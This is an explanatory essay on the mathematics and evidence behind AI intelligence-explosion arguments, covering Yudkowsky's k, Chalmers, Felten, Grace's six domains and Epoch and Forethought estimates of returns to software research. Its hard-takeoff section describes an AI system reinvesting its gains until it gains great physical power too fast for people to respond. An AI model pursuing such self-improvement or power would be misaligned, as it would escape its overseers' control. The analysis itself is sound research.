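The simplest example uses speed. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then programs running on those computers take over the work. The first doubling takes 18 months. The programs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that takes four and a half, and the total time never exceeds 36 months. If the programs could move to each slightly faster chip as soon as it existed, their speed after t months would be 1/(1 − t/26) times the original. It would double after 13 months and become infinite after 26.

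No real computer can become infinitely fast, and a factory still takes time to make chips, however fast the chip designers think. Yudkowsky used this version because faster minds are easier to imagine than smarter ones, but he expected better algorithms to matter more.

Yudkowsky once asked Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, about his chart showing computing power growing at the usual rate even after a thousand-dollar computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought that much faster engineers should make computing power grow faster than the trend. Growth would stay at the usual rate only if chips became harder to design at exactly the rate the engineers improved, and he saw no reason to expect that.

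*Why AI may not foom*, an essay older than Yudkowsky's report, offers a simple model of this race between ability and difficulty. It ranks all possible improvements to an AI system from most to least benefit per unit of effort, then divides them into tiers that each double the quality of the software. If each tier is twice as hard as the one before, a system that is twice as good completes it in the same time, which produces steady exponential growth. Growth slows if the difficulty more than doubles from tier to tier and accelerates if it less than doubles.

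Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| Difficulty of each tier compared with the last | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.5 years | 2.25 years | 38 years | 113 years |
| 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 7 months | 27 days | 3.8 years |

### Stalling or breaking through

Yudkowsky concluded from folding in that a self-improving mind without outside help must either "bottleneck" or "break through". A mind too weak to find significant improvements gets stuck, as every AI system had by 2013, while one strong enough to find them starts to improve itself and grows stronger as it does. Some minds in between would improve slowly and steadily, but he thought this range need not be wide, and that any mind in it would be moving towards an intelligence explosion.

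An optimizing compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into faster machine instructions, is an example of self-improvement that soon stops. Someone can run a compiler on its own code to get a faster compiler, but the new one performs the same optimizations as the old one, so running it on itself again gains nothing. Yudkowsky guessed that an intelligence explosion would need much more than a better compiler.

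The tier model partly supports him. Growth is steady only if difficulty exactly doubles with each tier, and there is no obvious reason it would. But if difficulty came close to doubling, growth could stay nearly steady for a long time. If each tier were 1.9 times as hard as the last, the tenth doubling would still take more than seven months. By then the software would be about a thousand times as good, after just over eight years of fairly regular progress.

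The words "without outside help" also matter. In the reactor, uranium atoms that split spontaneously kept supplying neutrons, so the count settled at a higher level each time k rose instead of falling to zero. Human researchers can likewise keep supplying an AI system with improvements. If k is 0.9, each improvement they make leads to ten in total, including the original. AI research would then go much faster than it does with people alone, but it would still depend on the supply of human ideas. Someone who saw only the tenfold increase could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

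### What a hard takeoff supposes

A "hard takeoff" is an intelligence explosion too fast for people to respond to. Yudkowsky imagined one starting in a project run by a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government. He thought the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last years or seconds. His scenario makes four suppositions:

1. An AI system can make major gains, and not just minor ones, by doing better computer science than the people who invented it.
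2. It can make large gains from computing power that it already has or can quickly obtain, without building new chip factories or waiting for anything else with a long, unavoidable delay.
3. It can keep reinvesting these gains until it is hugely better than people at solving problems.
4. It can turn that advantage into great power in the physical world, starting from the technology that people already have.

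The argument depends mostly on the supposition that reinvestment can be sustained. An AI system could beat its inventors at computer science, make its own code much more efficient, and still run out of improvements once it was twice as able as a good research team. This one-time gain would be valuable to its owner, but it would not amount to an intelligence explosion.

The supposition about physical power has little to do with returns. Yudkowsky's example was predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which he treated as a threshold on the way to microscopic factories. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a specialised program from DeepMind, predicted many protein shapes almost as accurately as laboratory experiments do. No rapid takeover of industry followed, though designing working machines out of proteins is a harder task. AlphaFold 2 showed that a narrow program could pass his threshold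 without any general ability to improve itself.

Yudkowsky also asked how fast the system could improve if neither it nor anyone else deliberately slowed its progress. He chose this case because a policy to slow an explosion is needed only if the explosion would otherwise be fast. His four suppositions therefore describe the greatest possible speed, and a cautious developer or government might keep the actual speed well below it.

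### The proportionality thesis

The philosopher of mind David Chalmers had broken the argument for an intelligence explosion into steps a few years earlier. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) used "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argued that people will build AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it. By "soon" he meant within decades, which he considered a cautious reading.

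The step from AI+ to AI++ requires that the improvements not shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers, as quoted by Yudkowsky, called this the "proportionality thesis", which holds that within a certain class of systems, an increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If one generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, its successor will be 10 per cent more intelligent again. After 25 such generations the machines would be about 11 times as intelligent as at the start, and after 50 about 117 times.

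Chalmers considered diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to the thesis. He answered that small differences in ability often make large differences in results, an argument that *Why AI may not foom* reproduces. Alan Turing, for example, was not very different from an average person, yet he helped to design the computer. Chalmers thought a 10 per cent gain in ability might well lead to a next gain of more than 10 per cent.

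Turing worked after centuries of mathematics and alongside engineers who could build what he described, so his ability alone does not explain the difference in results. The example also compares two people working on a problem that nobody had solved. It shows that a cleverer designer can achieve much more, but not that the designer's successor will find equally valuable work left to do.

The thesis also doesn't specify a timescale. Each of Chalmers's 50 generations could take a week or ten years, and the machines would be just as intelligent at the end. *Why AI may not foom* supplies a rate by assuming that an AI system arrives in 2080 and matches all the world's AI researchers combined. If research began in 2000, the software contains 80 years of their work, and the system adds one more year's worth each year. The software would then improve exponentially, but at only 1.25 per cent a year,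 so its quality would take more than half a century to double.

That calculation depends heavily on the amount of hardware. The essay assumes that doubling the hardware doubles the speed at which the system finds improvements, so if the system's owner had a thousand times as much to spare, the doubling time would fall from about 55 years to 20 days. The essay's author recognised this danger and recommended keeping the system away from additional computers. The figure of 80 years is also a poor measure of quality, because it would be accurate only if a year of research in 2005 improved AI by exactly as much as a year in 2075.

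### What k would be measured in

Improvement has no natural unit, and the choice of unit affects how returns appear to grow. If every doubling of computing power adds 60 Elo points to a chess program's rating, each equal step in rating requires exponentially more computing power, which looks like the fizzle. But 60 points also raise the same program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 41 per cent, so those odds grow roughly as the square root of computing power.

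The proportionality thesis has the same difficulty, since a 10 per cent increase is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. If the Elo scale started a thousand points higher, a rise from 2,000 to 2,200 would become a rise from 3,000 to 3,200, and the same improvement would be less than 7 per cent instead of 10. Chalmers assumed that some measure gives every system a value for intelligence, and acknowledged that someone might deny this.

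Chalmers also distinguished intelligence from speed. By his definition, a machine that runs faster but is otherwise unchanged is no more intelligent, so there could be a speed explosion without an intelligence explosion, or the reverse. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, developed the distinction in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, his 2012 response to Chalmers. If a simulated society and everything around it ran a thousand times as fast, its members would notice no change. An outsider would see a thousand years of the society's history pass in one year, but its members would not have become any cleverer.

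Greater speed and greater intelligence can both help a project stay ahead of a rival by bringing the next discovery sooner, but they may not help equally. Yudkowsky guessed that adding more minds would help least, making them larger or faster would help more, and improving their design would help most. Extra processors can't always speed up a single line of thought, and he thought no number of chimpanzees could replace a human researcher. If he was right, k would depend on how a system used its gains as well as on how large they were.

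Returns also differ between tasks. Suppose an AI system can improve both its coding and its experiments. Each improvement in coding leads to half a further improvement in coding and one in experiments, while each improvement in experiments leads to half an improvement in each. A system that improved only one of the two would have a k of 0.5 and would soon stall. If it improved both, each generation of improvements would eventually be about 21 per cent larger than the last, giving an overall k of about 1.21. A single k can therefore summarise several tasks, but calculating it requires knowing how much progress in each task helps the others.

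Differences in k between levels of ability are harder to summarise. A system might have a k of 1.2 for twenty generations and 0.8 after that. At its peak it would find 38 times as many improvements per generation as at the start, but within another seventeen generations it would find fewer than at the start. Whether it became superintelligent would depend on how much the improvements were worth, not only on whether k began above 1.

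Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He wrote that his three cases were points on a spectrum that reduces several dimensions to one, and that no single law of growth covers chips, science, evolution and the economy. He was even willing to leave intelligence undefined when discussing the intelligence explosion, calling it the "smartish stuff" that lets brains play chess and invent guns.

Early critics also doubted the comparison between cognitive reinvestment and a nuclear chain reaction. *Why AI may not foom* objects that a reactor gives no clue to how quickly an AI system would improve, and that thinkers who run out of quick insights turn to slower, more thorough searching. This makes a complete stall less likely, but it does not make slow progress explosive. A reader of Yudkowsky's online summary objected that if investment worked like a chain reaction, whoever earned the highest return should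 already own the world. Someone replied that humans have come fairly close to that, compared with other animals. The reply fits competition between species better than competition between firms, where knowledge spreads and competitors catch up.

### Curves that nobody had written down

Yudkowsky presented all this as an open problem. He wanted researchers to turn each position in the debate into growth curves with quantified inputs and outputs, then identify which curves history rules out. After that, they could express the positions in one common model and, if possible, calculate the probability of each outcome. He estimated that the whole project would take at least a doctoral thesis. He thought the first researchers to attempt it would most likely answer "Dunno" when asked whether there would be an intelligence explosion.

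He was still confident of the answer, because he believed that most regular growth curves that do not lead to an explosion are inconsistent with history. Until somebody wrote the curves down, nobody else could check that claim, and a critic could equally believe the same about most of the curves that do lead to one.

Researchers have since written many such equations. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists examples from 2017 to 2025 and describes a common approach in which a system's present capability determines how fast it rises. This is folding in, expressed as a differential equation. Researchers must still decide what the capability variable, A, measures before they can compare the equation with any data.

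## The evidence offered for high returns

With no self-improving AI system to measure in 2013, Yudkowsky looked at how brains, computer programs and chips had improved, and asked whether each gain had been much harder to achieve than the one before it. He began with human evolution.

### Brains and natural selection

Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have about six times as much prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning. Yudkowsky attributed most of the difference in ability to better design. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early upright-walking relative of humans, into a modern human, the change should have taken much less than the five million years it did. From the fourfold difference, he concluded only that equal gains in intelligence do not always require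 exponentially more computing power, because evolution had produced human intelligence without making the brain a hundred times larger.

Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 per cent, the body could use the energy saved for something else, such as the immune system, or for a bigger brain. If extra thinking brought little further benefit, natural selection would favour using the energy elsewhere, and brains would shrink. In the same way, a household whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on lighting after buying more efficient bulbs. But the brains of human ancestors grew as their design improved, so Yudkowsky inferred that better design had made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists use the term Jevons paradox for cases like this, in which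 more efficient use of a resource leads to greater use of it.

This is good evidence that returns did not fall sharply over most of human evolution, but it doesn't show how large they were. It also combines two effects: how much a larger brain improved thinking, and how much better thinking increased the number of surviving offspring. If early humans increasingly competed by outwitting one another, a small mental advantage could have produced more and more offspring even while further improvements in thinking became harder. Yudkowsky acknowledged one version of this, in which everybody wants to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer than the rest. An AI system working on a scientific problem doesn't get this extra benefit from being slightly better.

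Brain growth may also have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky accepted that the benefits of larger brains could have levelled off recently.

Yudkowsky also argued from the timing of human evolution. By his rough dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to reach *Homo sapiens*. If the second step had taken ten times as long as the first, it would have taken 32 million years. He admitted that these species are arbitrary markers, and that nobody has shown the two steps to be equal improvements in intelligence. He relied more on the general record of brain sizes, tools, campfires and throat shapes, which looked to him like steady or slightly accelerating progress.

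He added that if returns had fallen steeply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, just as many species are poisonous and none is so far ahead that it dominates the rest. This argument is weaker because humans did have close competitors. Neanderthals survived until about 40,000 years ago, and humans may have no rival today only because they displaced the others.

### Stronger selection and the spread of a mutation

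Equal periods can contain different amounts of natural selection. As human ancestors came to depend more on their brains, selection probably acted more strongly on intelligence. If it was ten times as strong during the later 1.8 million years, that period contained 5.6 times as much selection as the earlier 3.2 million. Progress could then look steady even though each improvement needed far more selection than the last.

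Yudkowsky took this objection seriously, and cited a claim that human genetic change had become a hundred times faster since the start of agriculture. He replied with two results from population genetics. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers an advantage *s*, so that they have on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as other members of the population. A single new copy has a probability of about 2*s* of eventually spreading to everyone. If it does spread, it takes about

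2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations,

where *N* is the size of the population and ln is the natural logarithm. For a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000, this gives 2 × 13.12/0.03, or about 875 generations. The mutation has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading at all.

If the advantage were ten times smaller, the mutation would need about 8,750 generations to spread through the population and would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of doing so. Evolution would therefore have slowed drastically if the benefit from each mutation had fallen sharply. Yudkowsky concluded that three things could not all be true: that humans are only slightly more intelligent than chimpanzees, that a lot of selection separates the two, and that the benefit of each mutation fell steeply along the way.

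But *s* measures offspring, so this argument also depends on how reproductive success relates to intelligence. Mutations that improve thinking less and less can keep spreading if the reproductive benefit of being slightly cleverer keeps rising. The formula limits how far the reproductive advantage of each successful mutation could have fallen, but not how far the improvement in thinking could have. Yudkowsky thought stronger selection removed the need to assume that returns had risen, and argued that they had stayed roughly constant.

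To apply this to AI, Yudkowsky argued that engineers should find intelligence no harder to improve than evolution did, because they can plan ahead. Evolution has rarely produced freely rotating wheels, since half a wheel is seldom useful, but an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and work backwards. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day, whereas a single useful mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread. Yudkowsky acknowledged that evolution has a long head start. He also noted that the evidence is biased, because observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, even if it rarely does.

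He expected plenty of room for improvement above the human level. People find it hard to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, even though their brains contain about a hundred trillion connections. This is a good reason to think the human brain's design is far from the best possible. It is much weaker evidence about how hard that design is to improve, since a system could have enormous room to improve and still need great effort for each step.

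### Language and accumulated culture

The comparison with chimpanzees may also exaggerate what a better brain can do. There are many more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can pass on what they learn. No one invented nuclear weapons alone. If most of the difference in achievement comes from language and shared knowledge, an AI system better designed than a human brain may not gain a comparable advantage over people, because people already have language.

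Yudkowsky considered a society whose achievements depend on how much thinking its members can accumulate. Suppose each member can use all of their own thinking and a fixed share of everybody else's. A hundred million people who share nothing have only one person's thinking each. A thousand people who share 1 per cent can each use about eleven people's worth, so the smaller group is ahead. If those thousand people share everything, each can use a thousand people's worth, but each of a hundred million people sharing 1 per cent can use about a million. Starting to share a little can therefore be worth much more than later moving from partial to full sharing.

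Another possible one-time gain is the ability to think in general terms. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so no one could build a more general kind of mind. Yudkowsky found this less convincing than the argument about language. Many people try and fail to learn linear algebra, so human minds clearly differ in what they can grasp.

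He agreed that human ancestors had crossed important thresholds, but doubted that all the important ones were in the past. People cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another, add brain tissue when they need it or rewrite their own mental processes. He also asked why the printing press had such large effects if language and writing had already captured most of the gain from sharing knowledge. These are good reasons to expect further thresholds, but they do not show that crossing one would make the next easier to reach. He conceded that a supposed one-time gain is hard to confirm or refute from growth records.

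### Software gains in chess

Computer programs leave better records than brains. In their 2012 survey, Muehlhauser and Salamon cited two chess machines that played Kasparov. Deep Blue, which beat him in 1997, ran at about 1.5 trillion instructions a second. Deep Junior, which drew with him in 2003, ran at about 15 billion. If the two machines were equally good, the computing power needed to match Kasparov fell a hundredfold in six years, halving about every eleven months.

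The hundredfold saving in computing power from Deep Blue to Deep Junior comes almost entirely from counting Deep Blue's chess chips. Yudkowsky's figure for Deep Blue leaves them out and is lower than the 15 billion instructions a second cited for Deep Junior, though the two units are not equivalent. The evidence that the two machines were equally strong is also thin, since it consists of two six-game matches against one player.

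### Grace's six domains

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace, a visiting fellow at MIRI, looked for evidence across a wider range of programs. She collected competition results, ratings and published test times, then tried to separate software gains from hardware gains. Her domains included Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a set of logical conditions, and mixed integer programming, a way of solving planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

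| Domain | Progress | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | 12 to 29 per cent less solving time a year, depending on the problems | Nearly constant |
| Games: chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | About half the gain |
| Games: Go | About one handicap stone a year over three decades | About half the gain |
| Physics simulations | Large speedups | About half the gain |
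| Factoring large numbers | About 5.5 more digits a year over two decades | Share unclear |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed roughly doubled each year for some programs | Held constant |
| Machine learning | Smaller and smaller gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Grace concluded that software had contributed at least half as much as hardware, and at most about the same amount. Progress was mostly smooth from year to year, although the largest recent jumps in chess came from one program, Rybka.

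The satisfiability results show the effect of software alone most clearly, because competitors ran their programs on the same machines in 2007 and 2009 and on similar ones in 2011. Grace compared the best times on 189 pairs of results for industrial and hand-made problems. On average, a problem took 35 per cent less time after two years, or 19 per cent less a year. The yearly reduction was 13 per cent between the first two competitions and 36 per cent between the last two, so progress was, if anything, speeding up.

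Solving times fell faster for harder problems, however. They fell by 24 per cent a year for problems that had first taken over 100 seconds, but by only 9 per cent for those that had first taken less than a second. Grace pointed out that if this pattern holds, progress on any particular problem should slow as programs get faster at solving it. Chance probably explains part of the difference, because a problem that took unusually long in one competition is likely to take less time in the next, even without better software.

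Grace warned that her examples might be unusually favourable. People tend to publicise areas where progress has been fast, and easily measured qualities such as speed may improve faster than usefulness. The physics results also came from a report arguing for investment in large simulations. For one problem in that report, better algorithms produced a ten-million-fold speedup between 1970 and 1995, compared with a thousandfold from hardware. AI Impacts later noted that machine learning had progressed faster in the years after Grace's study.

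### What the progress cost

The evidence from the two chess machines and Grace's study cannot show the returns on research, because it measures improvement but not the work behind it. Grace wanted to know how much improvement a year of an intelligent person's time produces, but most of her data covered results because effort was much harder to measure.

For example, suppose two programs each double in speed every year for five years. Ten people work on the first throughout, so each doubling takes ten person-years of work. The second team starts with ten people and doubles in size every year, so its fifth doubling takes 160 person-years. You could not tell this difference from the programs' speeds alone. If AI systems took over the research and did twice as much of it per year after each doubling, progress would accelerate on the first program, where every doubling takes the same amount of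 work, but only stay steady on the second, where each doubling takes twice as much work as the last.

Yudkowsky could compare spending with results in the case of Intel. The company's spending on research and factories grew exponentially with each generation of chips, but computing power doubled faster than the spending did. This is better evidence about returns because it includes a cost, though that cost covers buildings and equipment as well as thought.

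He also mentioned scientific research, where returns looked much worse. The number of scientific papers published worldwide doubles about every 27 years, but he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspected that social factors were reducing the average researcher's contribution as fast as new researchers joined. He also considered whether discoveries become harder to make, which would affect AI researchers too.

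Recent estimates of algorithmic efficiency use much better data on software progress than Grace had in 2013, but calculating a rate of return still requires a measure of research effort.

### Felten's straight line

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. In a January 2018 post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, he observed that the ratings of the best chess programs had risen almost linearly for more than thirty years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms had grown exponentially.

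Felten then supposed that designing machines is like playing chess. If a machine's intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its logarithm, it grows roughly as T log T after a time T. T log T increases twentyfold between T = 10 and T = 100, compared with tenfold for linear growth. Progress would continue without exploding. Felten thought such diminishing returns were very plausible but did not claim to have proved them. He was disputing Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

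The straight line depends partly on the rating scale, because each equal gain in Elo points multiplies a player's odds by the same factor. A program that gains 50 points a year improves its odds against a fixed opponent by about a third each year, and by a factor of about 5,600 over thirty years (counting a draw as half a win).

Felten answered this objection in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He defined "ExpElo" as the exponential of the Elo rating and agreed that both scales give the same predictions. Any measure that grows linearly can be converted into one that grows exponentially. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it in arguments about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

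That is a reasonable way to choose a scale for chess players, but it doesn't show which scale is right for AI research. Winning odds are not a general measure of ability either. According to *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on measuring AI progress, winning odds are a natural measure of skill at a game because the purpose is to beat an opponent, but most work has no opponent. Even in chess, a program that never loses to people has infinite odds of beating them, but it is not infinitely better than they are.

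Grace's solution is to measure the output in the same units as the input. Better software contributed about 25 of the 50 rating points that chess programs gained each year. If doubling a processor's speed adds 60 points, which is one of the rough estimates she reported, then 25 points a year is equivalent to doubling software efficiency every 2.4 years. By this measure, the linear rise in ratings corresponds to exponential progress in software.

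Felten could accept that calculation, since he had already said that algorithms were improving exponentially. His objection would still apply if doubling the computing power made an AI system only slightly better at research. We can't settle this from the chess ratings, because chess programs don't design their successors. But the ratings do show that exponential growth in computing power can produce linear improvement on one reasonable scale, which is enough to cast doubt on the word "unquestionably".

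The scale does not explain every slowdown. The best chess programs were rated about 3,400 to 3,500 when Felten predicted that progress would level off near 3,600, an estimated rating for perfect play. Once a program plays perfectly, neither its Elo nor its ExpElo can rise. This limit comes from the game itself, and research may or may not have a similar one.

Measures of accuracy have a similar problem. Grace found that translation programs gained fewer percentage points as they improved, but suggested that a point gained at around 90 per cent accuracy may be more useful than one gained at around 30. Going from 90 to 91 per cent removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 30 to 31 removes about one in seventy.

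### Past growth rates and causal models

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to use such conflicting evidence. Hanson preferred the outside view, the psychologists' term for predicting a new case from the record of similar past cases. For example, people estimate when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's trip in detail.

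Hanson compared AI to the few occasions when growth had sharply accelerated: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In a 2008 blog post, he estimated that another transition would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double in a week to a month. He distrusted theories built on new and unmeasured concepts, arguing that such concepts are easy to invent and that people should first show that they work on familiar problems.

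Yudkowsky answered with the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s, US policymakers allowed more inflation to create jobs, because high inflation had been linked to low unemployment. Employers and workers then changed their expectations, and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should model the causes of people's behaviour, because an observed pattern may not survive a change in policy.

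Yudkowsky had the same doubt about Kurzweil's projection of Moore's law. He imagined minds thinking a million times as fast as people, able to do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and found it hard to believe that they would still need 18 months to design the next generation of computers. The example supports his claim that the trend would change, but not any particular new rate.

Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who took the outside view chose a different set of past cases. Kurzweil used Moore's law, and Hanson used farming and industry. Someone in an online discussion used past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky thought the method worked well for this year's Christmas shopping, which closely resembles last year's, but poorly when a new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. He also thought four transitions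 could not justify an estimate as exact as Hanson's.

Yudkowsky's model was harder to test than Hanson's forecast, which was specific enough to check and turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky admitted that his model made only vague predictions and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. Hanson distrusted new concepts because someone who can assume an unobserved "difficulty curve" can explain almost any growth record.

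For chess, the causal model Yudkowsky wanted would relate the strength of programs to their computing power and the total time engineers had spent improving the algorithms. Grace could estimate the computing power but not the time. Even when one person had written a program, she could not tell how many hours they had worked on it or how many of its ideas had come from other programmers.

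## Measuring the returns to software research

Economists already had an equation that relates research effort to results. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain how a country's productivity grows, and others have since used it for computer chips, farming and medicine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho applied it to chess programs and other software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). All three worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The equation gives the kind of curve Yudkowsky had asked for in 2013, with an input and an output that researchers can try to measure.

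### The equation

For AI software, the equation is

dA/dt = θ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. R is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ determines how much a larger workforce speeds up progress at any one moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because people duplicate one another's work.

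The exponent β determines how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θ R^λ A^(−β). A constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth indefinitely if β is 0, but if β is above 0, the percentage growth they produce slows as the software improves.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. When software efficiency doubles, the same machines can run twice as many artificial researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, because the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty.

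Economists usually express the returns to software research as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, is exponential if r equals 1, and slows but never stops if r is below 1.

For example, let β be 1 and suppose the first doubling takes three months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before:

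| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 months | 10.4 months | 5 years |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.6 months | 26 days | 17 months |

At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. At r = 1.2, each takes 0.87 times as long. With a first doubling of 3 months, the doubling times then add up to 3/(1 − 0.87), or about 23 months, when software efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

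Real software can't improve without limit, since no program will ever get expert-level thinking out of a pocket calculator. A well-known 1960 model also predicted unlimited growth for the world's population, fitting an accelerating curve that reached infinity in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. An r above 1 therefore means that growth accelerates for a while, and how long depends on how far the software is from its limits.

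The value of r also doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates, which depends on the difference between λ and β. In the example with r = 1.2, λ is 1.2, so researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. With smaller exponents in the same ratio, such as λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, each doubling would take 97% as long as the last, and the acceleration would be barely noticeable at first.

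### Why r is not k

Yudkowsky's k, the average number of further improvements that one improvement leads to, also has a threshold at 1, but a different one. Suppose each improvement adds the same amount to software efficiency and each round takes a month. If k is 1.1, each month brings 10 per cent more improvements than the last. This is exponential growth, which requires an r of 1 in Jones's equation.

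The parameters r and k also differ when they are below 1. If k is below 1, the chain of improvements ends. If r is 0.8 and β is 1, software efficiency eventually grows as the fifth power of time, so it has no upper limit, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. Anyone who read an estimate of r = 0.8 as a value of k would wrongly expect progress to stop.

The number k also leaves out how long each round takes, as it did for the neutrons in Fermi's reactor. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) calls this the generation time and argues that modellers have neglected it. Growth can reach infinity on a definite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero, so such growth is harder to achieve than models borrowed from economics suggest.

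Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Suppose the first doubling takes three months, the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on. The total length of these doublings has no upper bound, so the curve does not reach infinity on any date.

A minimum doubling time would make the prediction at r = 1.2 only a little less dramatic. If no doubling could take less than a week, the doublings would stop getting faster after the 19th. By then the software would be about half a million times as efficient as at the start, and its efficiency would still be doubling every week.

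### Estimating r from two growth rates

When software efficiency (A) and research input (R) both grow exponentially, r can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of R. The growth rate of A stays constant only if R^λ grows as fast as A^β, so the ratio of the two growth rates is λ/β, which is r. If software efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2.

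The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used this ratio in their 2020 study of whether ideas are getting harder to find. They often had trouble matching an output with the research behind it. For example, the price of light has a long and excellent record. But it fell because of research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to combine this research into one series. They left light out and reported the cases they were most confident in.

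Software presents the same difficulty. For chess programs, the input could be the few people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. A new field's leading teams often grow much faster than the wider field. Suppose software efficiency doubles every year, the leading teams double every nine months and the wider field doubles every three years. Using the leading teams as the input gives an r of 0.75, while using the wider field gives 3, so the choice of input determines whether the model predicts an explosion.

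Erdil and colleagues used more elaborate statistical methods that allow for random variation and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when the chess program Stockfish adopted a neural network. They also tested whether research input helped explain the record at all. Often, no measure of input made the equation fit significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect. Nobody believes that, so the data are probably too poor to show the effect. Grace lacked data on effort in 2013, and better statistics had not solved that problem eleven years later.

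Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects Epoch's central estimates:

| Area | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 |

Epoch had the best data for computer vision, where it compared the number of researchers from 2012 to 2022 with the computing power needed to train a program to a given accuracy. Even there, the estimate of r ranged from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data were compatible with either slowing or accelerating growth. Epoch's preliminary work suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

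The vision estimate concerns the computation needed to train a program, whereas the argument about copies requires programs that need less computation to run. These are different quantities, though they often improve together. The researchers in the data also had more computing power every year, which may account for some of the progress credited to them.

Forethought allowed for several kinds of progress that Epoch's figures leave out, such as new abilities, and estimated r at roughly 1 to 4. It lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for the case in which hardware stops growing. Even a low r would allow a period of rapid change. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and software first doubles in a month. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but the software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year.

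### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought's second paper of 2025, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, settles on a median r of 1.2. It reaches this figure by starting from the estimate for computer vision and making five adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
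| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines for which to invent new methods | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the starting one only because large increases and decreases nearly cancel. The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, for instance, depends on an estimate of how valuable better models are relative to more copies of the same model. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7, studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and the paper uses 2. With the other steps unchanged, a factor of 1.7 would give a final r of about 1.0, and 2.5 would give 1.5. The paper's range of 0.4 to 3.6 reflects what was known at the time more fairly than its median does.

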